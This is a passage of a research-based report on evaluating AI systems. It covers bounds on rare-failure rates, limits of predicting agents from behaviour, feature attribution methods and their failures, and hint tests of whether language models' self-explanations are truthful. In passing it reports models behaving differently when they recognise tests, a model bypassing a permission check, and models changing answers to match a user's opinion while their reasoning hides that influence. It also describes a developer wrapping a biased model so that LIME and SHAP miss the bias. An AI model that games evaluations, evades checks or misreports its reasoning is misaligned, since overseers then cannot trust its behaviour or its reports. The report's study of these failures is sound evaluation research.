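CHIVE ignores behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses because it would need more runs to measure it. Many of the failures that people worry about are far rarer than that. If a behaviour has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies

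(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula that small medical trials can use to calculate the upper limit on an error rate when no errors have occurred. After 30 runs without an error, the 95% upper limit is still about 10%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one. At a rate of one in a million, a chatbot that gets ten million such requests a day would still fail about ten times a day.

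The formula also assumes that the tester would notice the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for serious harm when it reports that a drug caused none. The same question applies when a classifier reads a model's responses and finds no failures.

Researchers have found ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs with fewer runs. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some requests produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. The paper steers the model and uses statistical techniques for rare events to estimate such probabilities with 5% of the samples that plain repetition would take. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) looks across many requests instead. It takes the ten on which the model was most likely to misbehave, fits a straight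 line to how quickly such extreme cases become rarer, and extends the line to the number of requests expected after release. This saves a lot of computation, but the forecast depends on ten cases and on the trend continuing in a straight line beyond them.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, a forecaster who says it never happens has an average Brier score only 0.000001 worse than one who gives the correct probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes other proper scores, which depend on how many times too high or too low an estimate is. These scores can also be set to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, which makes sense if the event is a catastrophe.

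### Tests that look like tests

Three million runs bound the failure rate only under the conditions tested. A model may behave differently if the prompt reveals that it is being tested, and repeating the same test won't correct for this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) say that most safety evaluations are unrepresentative of real use and generally recognisable as tests.

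A method developed at OpenAI by Williams and colleagues starts from real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers keep the beginning of each conversation and have the new model write the next response. They use the rate of bad responses to forecast the rate after release, and OpenAI can later compare the forecast with the actual rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in tests with GPT-5 models the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. That is encouraging, but trends are easier to predict than rates, and people may use a new model for things they never tried with the old one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method is also less precise for very rare behaviour.

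### Incidents that nobody can repeat

CHIVE can test an explanation of Gemma's error because Gemma still makes the error. If the bank has retrained its model since refusing the applicant, a new run shows only what the new model does with her file. If an AI agent deleted some files after searching the web, an investigator may have to recreate the files and websites as they were at the time. And if the agent deletes the files in only one of 1,000 repeats, seeing no deletions after an edit doesn't show that the edit made a difference.

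Investigators often want explanations most in such cases. Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy, because anyone able to run the target model could make the edit and see the result without a prediction. Anthropic's published safety assessments of its models instead contain claims, for example that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a claim is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the check if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate. That is a prediction, but testing it would take a prompt that changed only the model's view of the bypass, and such prompts are hard to write.

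### What past behaviour leaves open

Forecasts for new conditions have a further limit that even unlimited data about the old conditions would not remove. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about a system's decisions in a situation where nobody has seen it act.

The assumptions favour the observer. The system behaves as if it has a causal model of its surroundings, though it need not physically contain one, and it chooses whatever this model rates best. The model is "grounded", which means it gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the conditions already observed. The observer knows those probabilities too, and which outcome the system is trying to improve.

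The observer still doesn't know which model the system uses, only that it is one of those that fit the data. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it isn't the best one under any model that fits. They call the system strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients have a blood-pressure reading of 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. The hospital now considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's reading to 1. The table shows whether A and B work for each type in the old conditions, and what two possible internal models imply about patients on the second drug:

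| Type of patient | Usual reading | Old conditions: A / B | Second drug, model 1: A / B | Second drug, model 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

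Both models fit all the observations, and both recommend B in the old conditions. For patients on the second drug, an AI with model 1 would choose B and an AI with model 2 would choose A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose reading was always 1. Nobody has seen the other types with a reading of 1, so the data don't constrain what the AI "believes" about them in that case.

Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. B works for both types and A for only one, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. The other 60% could change that by up to 60 points in either direction. B's total advantage in the AI's model is between −40 and +80 points, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

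Let s be the share of past patients who already had the new reading, and g be B's advantage among them. In a case as simple as this one, the observer can rule out A only if s × g is greater than 1 − s. Here s is 0.4 and g is 0.5, so s × g is 0.2, which is less than 0.6. If g were the same but 90% of past patients had had the new reading of 1, s × g would be 0.45 and 1 − s would be 0.1, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Since g can't exceed 1, the observer can't rule out A with any amount of data unless more than half of past patients had the new reading.

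Vaguer changes make the AI's decisions harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Observations from several environments narrow the possibilities, as does knowing which factors cause which. Looser assumptions widen them. For instance, if the AI's probabilities are only roughly correct, B's possible advantage in the example runs from −55 to +88 points.

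These results concern what an observer can guarantee. A forecaster might still do well in practice if real systems tend to have simple or typical models, and the theorems neither assume nor rule out that they do. Behaviour across many tasks also reveals more than behaviour in one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a proof that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, which an observer can recover from its choices. The recovered model gets more accurate as the goals involve more steps. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the goals, and without that knowledge the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also shows that where the agent isn't competent, a recovered model can account for its behaviour and still describe the environment incorrectly.

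The hospital can check more directly by giving the AI records of invented patients who take the second drug and noting which treatment it recommends. The hospital then observes the AI's decision instead of inferring it, but only for changes that the hospital has thought of in advance.

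## Do feature attributions describe what the model does?

A hospital with hundreds of facts about each patient can't test every possible change to them, so it would help to know which facts mattered to the AI's recommendation. Feature attribution methods try to show this by giving each fact a number for how much it mattered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. In the explanation, the patient's sneezing and headache count in favour of the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge of flu.

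Feature attribution scores depend on how the method defines a contribution, as well as on the model. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, three widely used methods, each define it differently.

### How the methods compute their numbers

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which makes thousands of altered copies of the input and runs the model on each one. For a text, a copy leaves out some of the words. For a photograph, it greys out some patches. LIME then fits a linear formula g to the outputs of the model f, choosing the weights that minimise

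Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights in the formula are the attributions. The user limits the number of features in the formula so that people can read it.

The formula is only meant to hold near the original input. If the model is highly nonlinear there, no linear formula will fit well, though LIME can report how good the fit is. LIME also generates the copies randomly, so two runs can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to it.

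*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average output and fills in the input's features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which the features are filled in, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

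SHAP can explain the loan applicant's refusal by comparing her with someone the bank approved, who has an unlisted postcode and an income of 35,000. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If SHAP replaces the approved person's income with hers first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and adding her postcode then changes nothing, so income gets the whole 1. If it replaces the postcode first, the postcode gets the whole 1. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.5. This is a fairer account of her refusal than the bank's letter, which mentioned only her income.

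Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers has three properties they wanted. The numbers and the starting value must add up to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. But the proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP can replace an absent feature's value with values from randomly chosen applicants, or only with values from applicants who resemble this one in the features already filled in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these choices give the same numbers only when the features are independent of one another. In the bank's records, people from the listed postcodes mostly use two branches. If SHAP uses similar applicants, filling in one of those branches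 makes a listed postcode, and therefore a refusal, more likely, so the branch can get a large number even though the bank's model never reads it.

Integrated Gradients applies to models such as neural networks, for which a computer can calculate the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. They therefore choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

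IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The numbers add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still divide that difference in incompatible ways. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is 0 for both, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number at every point between the baseline and the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution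 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to claims that the method is unique, and gives different sets of requirements that only Integrated Gradients meets.

None of these methods describes a mechanism. Sundararajan and colleagues explicitly require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. So attributions can't be used to distinguish the bank that always reads the applicant's income from the bank that stops at a listed postcode. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the mechanism will reject attributions for that reason alone. Others can still ask whether the numbers correctly describe how the output depends on the input.

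### A model with one input

According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), people commonly take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution near zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. For instance, one team used Shapley values to study eligibility criteria for cancer drug trials, and concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

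Both readings can be wrong even for a model with a single input. For example, a model might score an applicant who holds x credit cards as f(x) = x for x up to 2 and f(x) = 4 − x above that, so the score rises up to two cards and then falls. Since x is the only feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 must both attribute the whole difference f(x) − f(0) to it.

| Cards (x) | Score f(x) | Attribution f(x) − f(0) | Effect of one more card |
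|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | score rises |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | score falls |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | score falls |

If an applicant with three cards learns that they contributed +1 to her score, she might take out a fourth, which would cut her score from 1 to 0. An applicant with four cards would learn that they contributed nothing, although closing two of them would raise his score by 2.

The arithmetic is correct, since someone with three cards scores 1 more than someone with none. But the applicant wants to know what happens if she changes the number of cards a little, and she can't learn that from a comparison with zero cards. Changing the baseline can even reverse the sign. The attribution for three cards is 1 if the baseline is zero cards, 0 if it is one, and −1 if it is two.

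The same thing can happen with two features. Suppose another bank refuses applicants only if they have both a listed postcode and an income under 30,000. SHAP again assigns 0.5 to each feature for the refused applicant, because the output changes only when the second feature is filled in, whichever order is used. At this bank she could get a loan by changing either fact, whereas at the original bank she would have to change both. The SHAP values are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to work out which bank she applied to.

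### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their 2024 paper considers someone who wants to know what a model does when one feature changes by at most a small amount δ and everything else stays the same. The person must choose between two possibilities, such as a rising output and a falling one, using only the attribution.

They score this choice as doctors score a diagnostic test. Specificity is the chance of correctly answering "rising" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "falling" when it falls. Each is for the worst case among the models that behave that way. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. Someone who always answers "rising" has 1 and 0. Every form of guessing gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that attributions from a complete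 and linear method can't guarantee anything better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues designed it, isn't generally complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

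The theorem also needs two conditions. First, the baseline must include values of the feature outside the small range that the person is asking about, which a black image or a set of training data almost always does. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the two ways within the range and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size can meet this second condition.

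The proof uses a model that depends on only one feature. By linearity and completeness, that feature's attribution must equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. That average depends partly on the model's outputs far from the input, so changing those outputs can give the attribution any value without changing how the model behaves near the input. In the credit card example, a second model could output 0 for up to two cards and then rise by 1 for each further card. With three cards, both models output 1 and both attributions are 1, but one more card lowers the first model's output and raises the second's.

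SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that satisfying them guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their worst-case result matters for the models people actually train. The first concerns very simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They proved that, under certain conditions, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models, even though the models are too simple for the main theorem to apply.

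They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained 10 neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They checked how well the attributions showed whether raising a feature would be better than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 such versions.

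SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, which rarely affects a classification much, so these results may not apply to maps that people read region by region. The tabular results are harder to dismiss because lenders and hospitals use similar data, and the questions tested are ones a refused applicant would ask.

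### Where attributions are reliable

Attributions do describe a linear model correctly, but people can still misread them. If the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives each one its weight times its distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose every 1,000 of debt lowers a score by 1 and the average debt is 5,000. An applicant who owes 2,000 has an attribution for debt of −1 × (2 − 5) = +3, although more debt would lower her score. Anyone who knows the average can divide 3 by −3, her difference from the average in thousands, and recover the true weight of −1, which holds for every applicant and for changes of any size.

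SHAP is also correct, in a more limited sense, for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, such as the credit card model. A single attribution doesn't show the slope of the curve, but plotting the attributions for people with one, two, three and four cards (1, 2, 1 and 0) reproduces the curve exactly.

This fails when features interact. Jessica Hullman's account of a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg describes an extension of SHAP that also gives numbers to combinations of features. It recovers a model exactly if it covers combinations as large as those the model uses. Numbers for pairs would distinguish the two banks. At the original bank, each fact alone adds 1 to the refusal and the pair subtracts 1, while at the other, neither fact alone has any effect and the pair adds 1. But a model with 20 features has more than a million combinations, and nobody can read an explanation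 that long. Ordinary SHAP averages over all these combinations. Hullman concludes that the cases where researchers can prove these methods work are mainly simple ones, where people hardly need an explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient always shows whether a model's output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing.

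### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis. It can repeatedly change the watermark's pixels at random and rerun the model, concluding that the watermark matters if the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. This test never gives a false positive, and each additional run makes it less likely to miss a real effect.

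The number of runs needed depends on how abruptly the model's output can change. In their example, the output changes no faster than the input, and the hospital wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when the pixels change by up to 5%. For a single pixel, their formula gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n runs, so five runs are enough to exceed 90%. For 10 pixels that may change together, reaching that sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method can't search every combination of changes to a whole X-ray.

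The refused applicant needs only four runs of the bank's model, one for each combination of postcode and income, but the bank has to let her run it.

### Maps that survive random weights

Researchers had found practical failures of attribution methods years before the theorem. Many involved saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image by their importance to the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a map of what the network uses should change.

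When the researchers randomised the network's weights, the maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included each pixel's sign, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the output. With signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. However, in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several layers. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, so the bird's shape can appear in the map whatever the network does.

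In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could do no better than guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as a sensible explanation would. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images similar to some saliency maps. A map can therefore look convincing while containing almost no information about the network.

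Later work narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images used. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, the maps from Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and differed from those of a random network. In a picture with only one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight that object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own image classifier, whose maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised. The failure therefore depends on the method and the kind of image, and developers can check for it. Passing the test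 is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the network does with the image.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided entirely by race or gender. One predicted that every African American defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. They then wrapped each biased model f in a larger one:

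e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) if it looks artificial

Here ψ is a harmless model that ignores race and gender. Real cases are easy to distinguish from those LIME generates, because LIME adds random noise to every fact and may produce, say, a defendant with 2.7 previous convictions. Slack and colleagues trained a random forest to tell them apart.

They tested the method on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag race or gender as an important feature for any of the test cases. The bank could do the same by applying its list of postcodes to real applicants and deciding on income alone whenever an application looked artificial.

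This evidence concerns deliberate deception. It doesn't imply that LIME or SHAP would miss bias in a model that nobody had disguised, and they did identify the sensitive feature in the unwrapped models. But a regulator who uses these tools to look for discrimination has to consider that the company may have disguised its model, since it has a reason to hide discrimination. Running the model on altered cases may not reveal the bias either, unless those cases look real. Researchers were still working on defences six years later, in papers such as *SHLIME* (2025).

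### When methods disagree

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks in 2022 and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean the methods ranked the features identically. A doctor who used two of these methods might therefore get quite different rankings of what mattered for the same prediction.

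Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The example with the smaller of two numbers has two correct answers because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values define a contribution differently. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the known failures to such choices, including the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, and how a method alters the input. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report these choices when they publish attributions. The checklist would help readers work out why two lists of attributions differ, but a doctor would still need to know which definition fits her question about her patient.

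Their survey appeared in July 2026 but mostly covers research up to 2024, so it isn't new evidence of how often the failures occur in current models. The theorem holds regardless of how often they occur, and it applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients on any sufficiently flexible model, including networks built since 2022. Experiments are needed to measure how often people draw wrong conclusions from attributions in practice, and the rate could change as models do.

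### What people do with attributions

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They created this fault on purpose, though Zerilli cites the classifier as one whose fault an explanation exposed. The researchers showed 27 people ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

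| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, although the same people answered both times and some may have noticed the snow just by looking again.

Another experiment used a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right about 94% of posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% of pages from other websites. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers. This word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version by removing many such words. It scored lower on the original collection (88.6%) but higher on the other websites (69.0%). People with no training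 in machine learning could usually tell from the explanations that the second version would work better elsewhere, even though its score on the original collection was lower.

In another experiment, people read explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and made the classifier more accurate on the other websites, which the participants had never seen.

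These are real benefits, but nobody in these experiments had to predict what the model would do with an altered input, which is what the refused applicant needs to do. A rough list of the words a classifier uses is enough to show that it relies on "Posting", and LIME is good at producing such a list. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on simple models that used at most ten features for any case, it found more than 90% of those features. To decide whether to take out a fourth credit card, the applicant also needs to know whether it would help or hurt the application.

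Lundberg and Lee also reported user studies in which SHAP's numbers matched human intuition better than those of other methods, but this is evidence only that the numbers are plausible.

### Relying on wrong outputs

An explanation can also do harm if it makes people accept an output they would otherwise have questioned. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 review of the field's problems, cites research in which explanations from language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. It also cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a deliberately biased AI's predictions with explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. This is evidence against the idea that explanations protect people from a bad model, but it doesn't show that the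 explanations made things worse, because the drop also includes the effect of the biased predictions.

Hullman argues that researchers often measure reliance badly, because they tend to count every acceptance of a wrong output as overreliance. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time. If the doctor can't tell which outputs are wrong, she should accept all of them, including the wrong ones. An explanation that persuaded her to do this would make her accept more wrong outputs, but it would also raise her accuracy from 70% to 90%. An explanation does harm when it makes people accept outputs they had good reason to doubt, and counting accepted errors doesn't distinguish that from the doctor's case.

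### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution methods can accept most of this. Their best reply is that an attribution is an easy way to find out where to look, if the user has decided what question to ask and can check the answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* rejects post-hoc explanation as a way to earn the public's trust, but grants that the same tools help developers debug models. Oh's defence of using these tools in science also depends on an independent check.

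Ribeiro and colleagues describe a fault that attributions make easy to find. In one medical dataset, a patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Someone reading thousands of records and predictions would probably miss this, but the number would appear at the top of a list of attributions. The developer can then test the attribution by removing the number, retraining the model and measuring its accuracy on new patients. If the attribution was wrong, she has lost only the time the test took.

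This defence works much better for features that the list includes than for those it leaves out. A developer who sees a large attribution for a watermark will investigate and soon discover whether the watermark matters. If the attribution is zero, she is likely to move on, but a feature with zero attribution can still have a strong effect, as in the case of the applicant with four credit cards. So if she already suspects the watermark, she should cover it up and run the model again, whatever its attribution.

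## Do language models explain their own answers truthfully?

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can give a self-explanation, its own account in words of why it answered as it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave one when it said it had carried the 1 in 36 + 59, but researchers couldn't find that step inside it. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings made a similar mistake. To measure how common such errors are, researchers need many answers for which they already know something that influenced the answer. The simplest way to know this is to introduce the influence themselves.

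### The hint test

Suppose a researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the model answers A with the hint but B without it. The hint changed the model's answer, so a truthful explanation should mention it rather than give only reasons why A is correct.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) credit them with showing that models interpret evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seem fixed in advance. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the test to models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

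Hase and Potts give a more recent example. A woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had said he would have in the morning. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b answers "yes". When she adds that she thinks the answer is no, it answers "no". Its reasoning describes the act as minor and appeals to moral standards, but gives no sign that her opinion changed the answer. Hase and Potts say that the reasoning doesn't mention her opinion at all, but in the transcript they print, it does restate her opinion in passing. This explanation would therefore pass a test that accepted any mention of the hint, but fail one that required the explanation to credit the hint with an effect. Rates from different studies may not be comparable for this reason.

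An explanation can also cite a hint that had no effect on the answer. Researchers therefore need to measure how often explanations cite hints that changed the answer and how often they cite hints that didn't. If they measured only the first, a model that cited every hint would get a perfect score. Hase and Potts had a second language model read the reasoning and predict what the first model would have answered without the hint. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer.

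The test works only on models that follow hints. According to a summary by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore hints reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for its later model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test had stopped producing cases to check, which doesn't mean the explanations had become more truthful. Some openly available models still follow hints fairly often. In experiments by Hase and Potts, six hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam-style questions 35% of the time on average, and another six did so 16% of the time.

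An explanation can correctly say that the hint affected the answer and still be wrong about everything else. The test also misses a hint that would have been enough on its own to produce the answer but wasn't needed. Changing only the refused applicant's postcode has the same limitation.

Models can also give misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues found examples of this when they ran CHIVE, their method of testing explanations by editing prompts, on models that reason before answering. They also found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

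### Reasoning before the answer and accounts after it

The reasoning about the doughnut came before the answer, so researchers would call it a chain of thought. When a user sees an answer and then asks why, the reply is a post-hoc explanation.

For both reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it, Mayne and colleagues distinguish whether the text helped produce the answer from whether it correctly describes what did. The reasoning about the doughnut may well have helped produce the "no", because the model had already written it when it answered, but it didn't reveal the deciding factor. An explanation written afterwards can't have affected the answer, but it may still describe the causes correctly. They expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so they test only whether the description is correct.

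Two studies by the same researchers had conflicting results on whether explanations written before or after the answer are more useful for predicting a model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models acting as judges predicted how another model would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points with reasoning written before the answer and 31.5 with accounts written after it. For a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Judges could decline to guess, so part of these gains may come from guessing more often rather than more accurately. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of questions, below the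 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that a declined guess counted as an error.

Five months later, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a large difference. This time three small models answered questions about a passage from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The study also tested feature attributions put into words. A program found the parts of the passage that most affected the answer and inserted them into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". These are the gains over 1,204 pairs of questions, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

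| Explanation given to the predictor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Account written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution: most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

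Quoting one influential sentence helped much more than the explanation the model wrote afterwards. When another language model rewrote the attributions to read more fluently, most of the benefit disappeared.

The large gains from reasoning written beforehand are weaker evidence of truthful explanation than they seem. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, its accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama. In one printed example, the reasoning includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention a certain Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. A predictor can use this remark without learning anything about how the model reaches its answers.

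This may also be why the two studies disagree. Step-by-step reasoning about a passage tends to repeat facts that the next question might ask about, while a short account written afterwards has less room for them. The questions in the January study had no shared passage to repeat. But that study also used different models, so this is only one possible reason.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

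Mayne and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that self-explanations contain real information. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets.

Every model's explanations raised the average accuracy of the five predictor models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 11.0% to 36.5%, where NSG is the net share of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave better explanations of themselves, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

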